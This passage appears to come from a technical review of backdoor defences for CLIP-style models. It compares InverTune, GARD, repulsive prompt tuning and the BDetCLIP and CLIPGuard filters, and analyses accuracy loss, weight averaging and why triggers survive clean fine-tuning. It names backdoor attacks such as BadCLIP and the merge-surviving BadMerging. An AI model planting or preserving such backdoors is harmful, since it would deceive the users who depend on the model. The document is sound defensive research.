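where $a_i$ is a neuron's output, $s$ is the similarity between a clean image and its class description, and $s_0$ is that similarity before tuning. The first term makes the neurons respond the same way with and without the trigger, and the second preserves the match with text. With $\beta$ set to 0, the attack success rate fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, which is chance level. With the standard $\beta$ of 0.5, the attack success rate was 0.49% and accuracy was 55.3%, down from 58.3%.

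On ResNet-50, InverTune reduced the success rates of six attacks to about 1% or less. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points for five of them and rose for the sixth. On ViT-B/32, removing BadCLIP lowered accuracy by six points, so training only a few neurons doesn't guarantee a small loss. On a model without a backdoor, InverTune lowered accuracy only from 59.7% to about 59.1%, whereas Perturb and Recover lowered a clean model's accuracy by about five points.

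InverTune can also handle several backdoors in one model, though it may need more than one round. In a model with four BadCLIP backdoors, three still worked on 21% to 23% of images after the first round. After the second, each of the four worked on less than 2.5% of images, and accuracy had fallen by 3.6 points in total.

The later steps depend on finding the right label or a closely related one. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave these steps wrong labels for the mushroom backdoor, the attack success rate was still only 1.0% with "agaric", a type of mushroom, but 49.4% with "maillot" and 78.9% with "bee". The search covers only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a target with no closely related class among them could cause the same failure.

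Wang and colleagues found such a failure with a target that was on the list. They replaced BadCLIP's patch with an optimised pattern covering the whole image and kept the target "banana". InverTune, which uses a patch to search for the target label, incorrectly identified it as "screen", and the trigger still worked on 72.6% of images. When they supplied the correct label, the attack success rate fell to 3.5% at the same clean accuracy. But Sun and colleagues identified the target correctly for other image-wide triggers, namely Blended, SIG and WaNet.

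### Repair without finding the trigger

GARD, Wang and colleagues' own defence, avoids reconstruction altogether. It searches for changes that move an image's vector as far as possible from its original position, and then trains the encoder to resist them. For each clean image $x$ it creates two altered versions:

- The global version changes every pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range.
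- The local version has a 32 × 32 patch in the centre, whose pixels can take any value.

In both cases, six optimisation steps increase $1-\cos\big(f(x_{\text{altered}}), f(x)\big)$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.8\,\big[1-\cos(f(x_{\text{global}}), f(x))\big] + 0.8\,\big[1-\cos(f(x_{\text{local}}), f(x))\big]$$

with the clean vector $f(x)$ held fixed in the last two terms, so that the altered images move towards the clean one and not the other way round. The two steps alternate throughout training. GARD updates the model's weights in general, so it is a form of fine-tuning, but the extra terms act only on the response to disturbances.

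The search uses two versions, a global change and a local patch, because different backdoors respond to different disturbances. For BadVision, an attack that spreads a faint optimised pattern over the whole image, the global change raised the target's average probability by 30.6 points, while the local patch raised it by 0.03. For BadCLIP, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the global change by 0.1. The patch was twice as wide as the real trigger and in a different place, so the search doesn't require the trigger's size or position.

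Wang and colleagues compared GARD with InverTune and with Perturb and Recover on the same backdoored ViT-B/32 models. BadEncoder, one of the six attacks, plants a white patch in the image encoder without using captions. Each cell again gives accuracy and attack success rate in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended | Perturb and Recover | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 60.0 / 99.9 | 54.7 / 41.2 | 57.3 / 6.1 | 59.4 / 0.1 |
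| Blended | 60.2 / 99.9 | 51.6 / 0.1 | 58.3 / 2.0 | 59.2 / 0.01 |
| SIG | 60.1 / 99.6 | 54.8 / 43.2 | 58.6 / 9.9 | 57.6 / 0.9 |
| BadEncoder | 62.9 / 99.4 | 51.6 / 0.1 | 58.6 / 0.5 | 61.7 / 0.05 |
| BadCLIP | 60.6 / 99.9 | 53.7 / 19.6 | 58.0 / 4.7 | 61.0 / 0.8 |
| BadVision | 61.3 / 99.6 | 51.9 / 11.8 | 57.2 / 55.7 | 60.4 / 0.6 |

GARD is the only defence that keeps the success rate of every attack below 1%, and it also does so on ResNet-50. Both extra terms are necessary. BadCLIP still worked on 99.8% of images without the local term, and BadVision worked on 36.6% without the global term. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks designed with full knowledge of GARD, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. The tests don't include structured triggers such as stripes or text.

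GARD's accuracy figures make it look better than it is, because it trains on labelled ImageNet images with class-name prompts and is also tested on ImageNet. A control without the two extra terms reached 62.7% on the BadCLIP model and 63.4% on the BadVision model, both higher than before the defence. GARD's accuracy was 1.7 and 3.0 points lower than this control's, although it seems to lose almost nothing compared with the undefended models. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell by more than five points for BadNet, Blended and SIG, even with the advantage of training on ImageNet.

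Accuracy also falls more in image-text retrieval. For this test, Wang and colleagues trained GARD on captioned web images. On the SIG model, retrieval accuracy fell from 81.1% to 73.5%, which was lower than with any of the four other defences they tested.

#### Repulsive prompt tuning

A defender can also keep all the original weights and train a small addition to the model. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) adds 50 trainable vectors, called prompts, to the input of each later layer of a vision transformer. The layer processes the prompts together with the image-patch vectors, so they influence what it computes. The prompts make up 0.27% of the model's parameters.

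Ordinary prompt tuning on clean labelled images didn't help, and BadCLIP still worked 96.7% of the time. The "repulsive" version adds a term that pushes the image's features away from their old values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{2}{D}\sum_{d}\cos\big(c_d(x),\, c_d^{\,\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

Here $c_d$ is the vector that summarises the image at layer $d$, and $D$ is the number of layers with prompts. The first term requires the model to keep classifying the training images correctly, while the second falls as the new features become less like the old ones. The model is most likely to keep the features it needs to tell the classes apart. It doesn't need the response to the trigger to classify clean images, so that response tends to disappear.

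On ImageNet, BadCLIP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 2.8%, and the success rates of five other attacks fell to 0.11% or less. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the undefended model's. The repaired model correctly classified 53.9% of images with the BadCLIP trigger, compared with 55.3% for a clean model and 4.3% after CleanCLIP.

But the method also discards features that other tasks need. After tuning on ImageNet, the BadNet model's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 16.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. CleanCLIP lowered it only to 25.7%. The method lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 58.4% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues then used a repaired encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can describe images. The target no longer appeared in captions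 of triggered images, but the captions' BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human-written captions) fell from 6.2 to 4.5.

The prompts suit a user with one fixed classification task. They are also easy to remove, and removing them restores the original model, including its backdoor.

### Screening images before the model uses them

BDetCLIP, Niu and colleagues' method, rejects suspicious images and needs only the vectors that the model produces. It uses the two kinds of text from their wording experiment, GPT-4's descriptions of each class and the plain template followed by an irrelevant sentence. A clean photograph usually matches the descriptions better than the irrelevant text, but a triggered image is less sensitive to the difference. The score adds up this difference over all classes:

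$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{c}\Big[\cos\big(f(x),\, g_c^{\text{description}}\big) - \cos\big(f(x),\, g_c^{\text{irrelevant}}\big)\Big]$$

BDetCLIP rejects an image if $\Omega(x)$ is below a threshold. Checking 50,000 images took just over three minutes.

Niu and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. BDetCLIP scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on ImageNet for variants of BadNet and Blended, but only 0.694 for BadCLIP.

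An AUROC of 0.93 sounds good, but it doesn't show how many clean images a filter would reject. A rough conversion is possible by assuming that the scores of clean and triggered images form two bell curves of equal width. If the filter has to catch 95% of triggered images, its false-alarm rate is then

$$r = \Phi\big(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, 0.93 gives 33%, and 0.694 gives 82%. Running CleanCLIP first raised BDetCLIP's AUROC for BadCLIP to 0.909, but by the same estimate the filter would still reject 40% of clean images. The real rates depend on the shape of the curves, so a tester should measure them.

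#### What false alarms cost on each dataset

A rejected image gets no label, so it should count as a wrong answer. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the filter rejects a share $r$ of the images the model would have classified correctly, then

$$\text{accuracy with filter} = a\,(1-r), \qquad \text{loss} = a\,r$$

The table applies the two estimated false-alarm rates to the original CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on four datasets. It assumes that the filter rejects correctly and incorrectly classified images at the same rate. Accuracy is in per cent and losses are in percentage points.

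| Dataset | Accuracy without filter | Loss at 5% false alarms | Loss at 33% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 86.2 | 4.3 | 28.4 |
| Food-101 | 81.0 | 4.1 | 26.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 62.3 | 3.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 2.1 | 13.7 |

The same false-alarm rate lowers accuracy by more points where the model is more accurate, because more of the rejected images would have been classified correctly. The rate will also differ between datasets. BDetCLIP's score is a sum over classes, with 1,000 terms on ImageNet and 37 on the pets dataset, so a threshold chosen on one can't be reused on the other. The tester can choose a threshold for each dataset that rejects, say, 2% of a separate set of clean images, and compare how many triggered images get through.

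Counting the lost correct answers directly is best. Suppose a model labels 600 of 1,000 images correctly and the filter rejects 50 images, 30 of which the model had right. Accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. If the tester left out the rejected images, accuracy would be 570 out of 950, or 60%, and the filter would appear not to reduce accuracy.

Any triggered images that the filter misses still reach a backdoored model. If a trigger works 98% of the time and the filter misses 5% of triggered images, the attack success rate is about 4.9%, provided the missed images are as effective as the others. Niu and colleagues put triggers in 30% of their test images, but triggered images are likely to be far rarer in real use. If 100 images in a million were triggered, a filter that detects 95% of triggered images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would catch 95 triggered images and reject about 50,000 clean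 ones.

#### Painting over suspicious regions

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's CLIPGuard removes suspected triggers from images instead of rejecting the images. It covers each cell of a grid in turn and measures how far the image's vector moves. A segmentation model then outlines separate regions in the most sensitive areas. CLIPGuard measures how removing each region changes the vector and its match with the top predicted labels, then paints over the suspicious regions with plausible background.

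A false alarm now causes an error only if painting over part of the image changes a correct answer, so the loss in accuracy can be much smaller than the false-alarm rate. On STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, average accuracy over four attacks fell from 90.0% to 84.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 3.2%. Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from painting over the object, since covering a dog's face also changes the vector a lot.

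The second set of results, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy label "ImageNet", needs checking. The dataset is actually Imagenette, a subset of ten easily distinguished classes. The undefended ViT-B/16 averages only 58% on it, about what OpenAI's smaller ResNet-50 scores on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also report that painting over regions of the image cut the Blended trigger's success rate from 99.4% to 5.9%, but it is unclear how this could remove a trigger that covers the whole picture.

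CLIPGuard is also far slower than BDetCLIP. With the recommended 8 × 8 grid, it took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on Imagenette. At the Imagenette rate, 50,000 images would take about 13 hours.

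## Why accuracy falls on some datasets and not on others

An appendix to the TBAR study gives the clearest example of uneven accuracy loss. Abdelraheem and colleagues applied several defences to a ViT-B/32 with a BadNet backdoor, then measured zero-shot accuracy on two datasets that none of the defences had used for training. The datasets were CIFAR-100, which has tiny pictures of 100 kinds of animals and objects, and SUN397, which has photographs of 397 kinds of scenes.

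CleanCLIP lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.8% to 48.4%. RoCLIP, a pre-training defence applied here during fine-tuning, lowered it to 40.8%. On SUN397, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 56.5% with CleanCLIP and to 58.5% with RoCLIP. TBAR, which used the true trigger, left accuracy at 63.9% on CIFAR-100 and 61.5% on SUN397.

The table gives the drops in accuracy in percentage points, with each drop as a share of the starting accuracy in brackets. It also includes ImageNet and plain fine-tuning with the contrastive loss.

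| Dataset | Starting accuracy | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | RoCLIP | TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 11.4 (18%) | 15.5 (24%) | 23.1 (36%) | none |
| ImageNet | 61.7 | 10.3 (17%) | 10.3 (17%) | 11.7 (19%) | 2.4 (4%) |
| SUN397 | 63.2 | 6.8 (11%) | 6.7 (11%) | 4.8 (8%) | 1.8 (3%) |

RoCLIP reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 the most, but of the three methods that fine-tune on clean pairs, it reduced accuracy on SUN397 the least. Ranking the methods by accuracy lost therefore gives nearly opposite orders on the two datasets. The pattern was the same for the Blended trigger, but for WaNet, RoCLIP did worst on both datasets. Averaged over the three triggers, RoCLIP lost 25.4 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 12.4 for CleanCLIP and 10.9 for plain fine-tuning. On SUN397, all three lost between 6.4 and 7.2 points. RoCLIP's larger loss on CIFAR-100 is therefore consistent across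 triggers, but its smaller loss on SUN397 with two of them may be due to chance.

Both datasets started at about 63% accuracy, so both had plenty of room to fall. The difference between them therefore can't be due to near-chance starting scores, which hid RoCLIP's losses on pets and cars.

### Forgotten words or forgotten kinds of image

As on ImageNet, most of the accuracy CleanCLIP loses is due to the fine-tuning itself, which on average accounts for 10.9 of the 12.4 points lost on CIFAR-100 and for the whole loss on SUN397. The main question is therefore why training on 100,000 clean captioned web images makes a model worse at recognising other things.

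The usual explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights to fit the new data, and nothing in the loss preserves abilities that aren't needed for that data. If forgetting is the cause, accuracy should fall most on datasets that differ from the fine-tuning data, and might even rise on similar ones.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found both effects. They backdoored the image encoder of OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and cleaned it with their own defence, TSC, which combines training on clean data with a form of weight averaging. The clean data were about 120,000 photographs from COCO, each with five captions. These are the accuracies before and after, in per cent:

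| Dataset | Content | Zero-shot before | Zero-shot after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007 | everyday photographs | 71.2 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| STL-10 | ten broad classes | 94.1 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Food-101 | dishes | 67.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 29.9 | 17.2 | 82.4 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten broad classes, tiny images | 70.0 | 41.6 | 86.4 | 79.3 |

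Accuracy rose on VOC, whose 20 classes are all among COCO's object categories. It fell most on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Peng and colleagues suggest that COCO's photographs resemble VOC's but not those in the other two datasets, and that the model therefore lost features it needed for them.

The model may have lost accuracy on certain subjects, because captions seldom mention them, or on a certain kind of image. The table's results for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 separate these explanations. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The main difference is that CIFAR-10's images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10's are 96. If the model had become worse at recognising trucks in general, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts on both datasets. Instead it fell by 28 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 on STL-10.

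A second comparison also counts against forgotten vocabulary as the main cause. In the six-dataset test in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, CleanCLIP's accuracy was 44% below the original CLIP's on CIFAR-100 and 32% below it on CIFAR-10, in relative terms, but only 16% below it on Stanford Cars. Web captions mention cats and trucks constantly and hardly ever mention a particular model of Audi. Conceptual Captions also replaces many proper names with general words. If rare words were the problem, cars should have suffered most. (The baseline for cars may come from a larger encoder, in which case the true loss there is even smaller.)

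Rare words may still matter within a dataset. ImageNet has many classes that few captions mention, such as individual dog breeds, and accuracy fell more on ImageNet than on SUN397. Nobody in these studies checked whether the loss was concentrated in such classes. A tester could check this without extra training by counting how often each class name occurs in the fine-tuning captions and comparing the counts with the change in accuracy for each class.

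### Why tiny images suffer

A CIFAR image must be enlarged sevenfold to reach the 224 pixels these models expect, which makes it very blurred. Photographs on the web are rarely this blurred. Each 32 × 32 patch in ViT-B/32 then covers fewer than 5 × 5 pixels of the CIFAR image. The original CLIP still classified these images fairly well, presumably because its 400 million training pairs included some poor images, but further training on a small set of ordinary photographs does nothing to preserve that ability.

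On CIFAR-10, the cleaned model kept 53% of its above-chance accuracy in zero-shot classification but 91% with a linear probe. The encoder could still tell blurred cats from blurred trucks reasonably well, but it no longer placed their vectors closest to the right descriptions. The damage was therefore mostly to the match between images and words. There was also a smaller loss of visual features, since probe accuracy fell on every dataset except VOC.

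The vector for "truck" still matched sharp trucks in STL-10, so the loss of accuracy probably came from shifts in the blurred images' vectors rather than from the descriptions. A defence can therefore break the match between images and words for one kind of picture while preserving it for another with the same labels.

Blurred images may also be vulnerable because the scores of their top two classes were closer before the defence. Suppose a sharp photograph of a truck has a similarity of 0.30 with "truck" and 0.22 with "car", while a blurred one has 0.26 and 0.25 (invented numbers). If the defence lowers both "truck" scores by 0.02, the model misclassifies only the blurred truck. A tester can check this explanation by recording the gap between the top two classes for each image before the defence, then seeing whether the images with the smallest gaps are the ones the model later gets wrong.

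Low resolution doesn't explain every result. In the same six-dataset test, RoCLIP's model lost 14% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 21% on Food-101, whose photographs are much larger. Traffic signs are also an imperfect example of the effect of low resolution, because many of the images are small and their subject is unusual too.

A tester could largely settle whether low resolution explains the larger drop on CIFAR-100 by shrinking the SUN397 photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarging them again, and measuring every model on both versions. If CleanCLIP loses 7 points on the originals and 15 on the blurred copies, resolution is responsible. A loss of 7 points on both would mean that something else about CIFAR-100 is responsible.

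### Replaced captions and distorted images

RoCLIP lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 twice as much as CleanCLIP did. Resolution can't explain the difference, because both models were tested on the same images. The remaining possible causes are RoCLIP's replaced captions and distorted images.

Replacing captions could blur fine distinctions, which would explain RoCLIP's loss on CIFAR-100 but not its result on SUN397, where it lost no more than plain fine-tuning did. A photograph of an oak might get a caption about a maple, and after enough of these swaps the model would treat the two trees as the same thing. CIFAR-100 has both trees among its classes, but SUN397 also has many classes that are just as easily confused.

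The pre-training results don't show the expected pattern either. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on 3 million pairs, RoCLIP's probe accuracy fell by 7% in relative terms on Stanford Cars, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on aircraft. Cars and aircraft both require very fine distinctions, yet Cars had the smallest drop of all ten datasets and aircraft had a larger drop than CIFAR-10. RoCLIP also had a shorter training run in that comparison, which makes the individual drops hard to interpret.

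Training on distorted images could lower accuracy by teaching the model to ignore useful cues. A model trained on many pictures in altered colours or in grey learns to rely less on colour. This might matter little for a kitchen or a beach, which the model can recognise from the layout, but much more for a blurred orange, which has little besides its colour to distinguish it from an apple.

The evidence for this is weak. CleanCLIP also uses strong distortions, and on CIFAR-100 it lost 4.0 points more than plain fine-tuning for BadNet, 0.5 more for WaNet, and 0.3 less for Blended. In an ablation by Yang and colleagues, augmentation during pre-training helped. But pre-training from scratch is different because a new model can learn features that work for distorted images from the start, whereas a trained model has to give up some of the features it already uses.

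RoCLIP's large loss on CIFAR-100 may not be typical of the method. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, CleanCLIP instead lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, scoring 18.5 points below the original model, compared with 5.8 points for RoCLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues ran RoCLIP with the default settings of its public code but used another set of settings for both CleanCLIP and plain fine-tuning, so some of the difference may come from the settings and not from captions or distortions.

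Separating the effects of the pool and the distortions would take two more runs at the same settings, one with each alone. Testing on grey copies of the images would also help. If a defended model does much worse than before on colour images but about the same on grey ones, it has stopped using colour.

### How far the weights move

The same defence can also reduce accuracy by very different amounts on the same dataset. CleanCLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points when Bansal and colleagues applied it to a backdoored version of OpenAI's ResNet-50, but by 10.3 points when Abdelraheem and colleagues applied it to their ViT-B/32.

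The most obvious difference is the learning rate, which was 0.000001 in the first experiment and 0.00001 in the second. The models and data also differed, with 250,000 clean pairs in the first experiment and 100,000 in the second. The comparison alone can't show which of these differences mattered.

The second study contains a better comparison, because Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned the same ViT-B/32 twice on the same kind of data, first to plant the backdoor and then to remove it. The second row shows plain fine-tuning on the BadNet model. The numbers of steps are calculated from the amount of data, the batch size and the ten epochs.

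| Stage | Pairs | Steps | Learning rate | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the backdoor | 500,000 | 39,000 | 0.000001 | 63.3 → 61.7 | 65.6 → 63.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | 100,000 | 15,600 | 0.00001 | 61.7 → 51.4 | 63.8 → 52.4 | 63.2 → 56.5 |

The second stage had fewer than half as many steps as the first but reduced ImageNet accuracy by six times as much. Both stages used AdamW, in which a single step changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is therefore a crude measure of how far the weights can move, and it is four times as large in the second stage.

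This makes the learning rate the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Both stages used pairs from Conceptual Captions, so the forgetting can't be explained by unfamiliar data alone, which did little harm until the weights moved far enough. The second stage's less varied data and smaller batches may also have contributed.

Singh and colleagues found that a higher learning rate also removes more of the backdoor, so a small drop in accuracy is only impressive if the attack success rate is low too. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell only slightly, but the attack success rate was still 17%.

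Model size also affects how far accuracy falls. With the same settings, plain fine-tuning lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the larger ViT-L/14 by 5.2 points, about half the loss on ViT-B/32. RoCLIP lowered it by only 2.8 points, but the BadNet trigger still worked on 97.6% of images, so RoCLIP had evidently changed little that affected either accuracy or the backdoor.

A controlled test would start every run from one backdoored checkpoint and use the same clean pairs, batch size and number of steps. It would then vary two things:

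- **The learning rate**, for example 0.000001, 0.000003, 0.00001 and 0.00003.
- **The method**, starting with plain fine-tuning and adding distorted images, the single-encoder loss and replaced captions one at a time.

The tester would compare methods at settings that leave the same attack success rate, say 5%, instead of at the same learning rate. Repeating a few runs with half the data would show whether the number of image-text pairs separately affects accuracy. Each model needs both a zero-shot test and a linear probe on several datasets. The existing comparison of SUN397 and CIFAR-100 has no probe results, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the model lost features or because its features no longer match the text.

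### How bad forgetting can get

Fine-tuning on narrow data can reduce accuracy by much more than ten or twenty points. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model forget one class of images without losing anything else. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the image encoder of a CLIP ResNet-50 on the nine CIFAR-10 classes other than aeroplanes. They trained for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001, the same low rate at which Bansal and colleagues' model lost 1.4 points.

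Accuracy on the nine classes rose from 70.4% to 92.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.8% to 0.3%. On Food-101 it fell from 60.9% to 1.1%, which is chance level. STL-10, which has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, kept the most accuracy, but still fell from 92.0% to 41.7%.

A low learning rate is therefore safe only if the training data are varied. When a model is trained to tell nine classes apart, the loss does not penalise changes that make it worse at recognising other things, such as soup or spaniels. The type of encoder may have made the collapse in accuracy worse, because a ResNet's batch normalisation averages adapt to the blurred training images within a few hundred steps unless the tester freezes them.

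Fine-tuning on images that aren't blurred can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ImageNet photographs of three kinds of monkey, its accuracy fell to 25.6% on all of ImageNet and from 70.4% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10, which is close to chance.

The collapse can also be quick. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first made a ResNet-101 forget aeroplanes and then trained it on the other CIFAR-10 classes to repair the damage. ImageNet accuracy was 44.9% with five repair steps of 64 images each, 25.8% with 30 steps and 0.8% with 100. Accuracy on the classes used for repair peaked at 20 steps and then fell too. These figures are for models that they had already averaged with the original weights, which should have softened the effect.

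Testers can detect a loss of accuracy on unrelated datasets by measuring it several times during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the training classes does not reveal this loss, because it can be at its highest when accuracy on the unrelated datasets is already falling.

### Averaging old and new weights

If a defence has moved the weights too far, an obvious remedy is to move them part of the way back. With $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for those after it, and $s$ for the share of the old weights, the average is

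$$\theta = s\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

This takes no training, and a tester can try many values of $s$ quickly. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.60 and $s$ is 0.7, it ends up at 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues use averaging as the last stage of their own method. The table shows how the result depends on $s$ for the ResNet-101 that was meant to forget aeroplanes, with accuracy in per cent. (Their formula gives the share to the new weights, but the results only make sense if it belongs to the old ones.)

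| Share of old weights | Aeroplanes | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 42.7 | 22.4 |
| 0.65 | 8.8 | 63.2 | 41.2 |
| 0.7 | 12.8 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| 0.9 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| 1 (original model) | 69.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 |

None of the averaging shares both restores ImageNet accuracy and keeps accuracy low on aeroplanes, which the model was supposed to forget. At a share of 0.9, accuracy on both ImageNet and aeroplanes is almost back to its original level. At 0.7, the model still recognises few aeroplanes, but ImageNet accuracy is 19 points below the original.

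Accuracy on aeroplanes returns more slowly, however, and is still below 13% at a share of 0.7, by which point most of the accuracy on ImageNet has returned. If a backdoor behaved like this, a moderate share of old weights could undo much of the damage and leave the trigger ineffective. But forgetting a class and removing a trigger are different tasks, and a small patch may start working again at a much lower share of old weights than it takes to recover a whole class.

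The one direct test on a backdoored CLIP model is discouraging. Peng and colleagues tried an older method called mode connectivity repair, which fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and then looks for a good model between the two. Instead of a straight line it uses a curve, with an extra set of weights $\theta_m$ that pulls the path to one side:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_{\text{old}} + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m + t^2\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

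Training adjusts $\theta_m$ so that models all along the curve do well on clean data. The method preserved accuracy better than TSC on every dataset except VOC, with zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling only from 70.0% to 62.5%. But the trigger still worked on more than 99% of images in all five zero-shot tests. This may be because light fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor intact, and if both ends of the curve have it, the models in between probably will too. The result doesn't show what would happen if the new weights came from a model with no backdoor.

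TSC replaces the far end of the curve with a copy of the backdoored model in which the neurons in each layer have been reordered, along with their connections. The copy computes the same function, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Mixing the two sets of weights damages both the backdoor and the useful abilities, and training the curve on clean data restores only the useful abilities. TSC then puts the neurons back in their original order and builds a second curve towards the backdoored model to recover more accuracy.

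After two rounds of this, the trigger worked on at most 5.3% of images in any test. But the method also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 28 points, so avoiding the backdoor meant losing much of the accuracy that averaging is supposed to preserve.

Anyone who tries averaging on a cleaned model should therefore measure the attack success rate at every share of the old weights, with several triggers. A defender without the trigger sees only the rising accuracy and may keep too much of the old weights. The attacker can also prepare for averaging. Some backdoors disappear when a poisoned model is merged with others, but the BadMerging attack uses a trigger optimised to survive merging. In one test by Abdelraheem and colleagues, it still worked on 99.9% of images after they merged the poisoned model's weight changes with those of several clean models.

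## Choosing the data for post-training

Averaging is meant to repair a model that fine-tuning has already damaged. A defender may be able to prevent some of that damage by choosing different post-training data (the data used to train a model further after pre-training). This choice also affects how much of the backdoor survives.

### Why a trigger can survive clean data

A linear model with two features is enough to show the problem. Its score for "banana" is

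$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ measures how yellow the picture is, and $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model labels a picture "banana" if $s$ is above 0.5. Let $y$ be 1 for bananas and 0 for everything else. Training on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2$ with learning rate $\eta$ then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(s-y)\,x_i$$

Suppose the backdoored model has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. A photo of a banana scores 1, and a photo of a dog with the trigger scores 2, so the model classifies both as bananas.

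The defender now fine-tunes on clean pictures of yellow things, of which 40% are bananas and the rest are taxis and lemons. The best value of $w_1$ for these data is 0.4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the average update closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. After 18 steps $w_1$ is below 0.5, so the model no longer recognises bananas. But $x_2$ is zero in every picture, so $w_2$ doesn't change and the triggered dog still scores 2. More clean pictures wouldn't remove the backdoor, because $x_2$ would be zero in those too.

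Training on pictures that slightly activate the trigger feature helps, but slowly. Suppose the defender uses distorted pictures of other things, and the distortion sets $x_2$ to 0.1. Each step then shrinks $w_2$ by only a thousandth, because the small $x_2$ reduces both the error and the update computed from it. The trigger keeps working for nearly 1,400 steps. This fits the finding that CleanCLIP, whose distortions resemble noise, removes noise triggers much better than striped ones.

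Real networks differ from the two-feature model, mostly in ways that help the defender. Their features overlap, so a striped patch activates some of the same neurons as a fence or a shirt, and its feature is rarely exactly zero. The features also depend on earlier layers, which change during fine-tuning. A network can therefore stop detecting a trigger even if the weight linking it to "banana" never changes. This may be how plain fine-tuning removed the WaNet backdoor from an OpenAI checkpoint. But the BadNet backdoor survived plain fine-tuning in the model that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, much as the two-feature model predicts.

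Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, is in practice far too weak to erase an unused feature. At the settings Singh and colleagues used for Perturb and Recover, about 1,200 steps would shrink a weight by at most four millionths of its value.

### Isolated and shared features

The two features in the example behave differently because ordinary images use only one of them. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in language models, but they did not test CLIP-style models or backdoors.

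Researchers pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on web text, trained them further on a target subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. Some of the models had also seen music data during pre-training, at most once. Right after the music stage, early exposure made almost no difference to how well a model predicted music text. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had forgotten less. Models with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

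To explain this, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network with three kinds of feature:

- **Invariant features** need the same weight in every task.
- **Shared features** (they call them "inconsistent") are active in every task, but each task needs a different weight.
- **Isolated features** ("specialised") are active only in the target data.

With early exposure, the network learns the isolated features, and the chemistry data can't overwrite them because that data produces no gradient for them. Without early exposure, the network can't learn these features later. In a two-layer network, a feature's total weight is a product $ab$, and the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so if both are zero, neither changes. The network then has to learn music by changing shared features, which the chemistry stage overwrites.

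If this carries over to CLIP, a backdoor planted during pre-training should sit largely in isolated features and be hard to remove, while one added later to a finished checkpoint should rely more on shared features and be easier to remove. Plain fine-tuning did remove much more of the BadNet backdoor from a ViT-B/32 checkpoint than from the model trained from scratch, but different teams tested the two models. A proper test would poison the same type of encoder early in one run and late in another, then fine-tune both on the same clean pairs.

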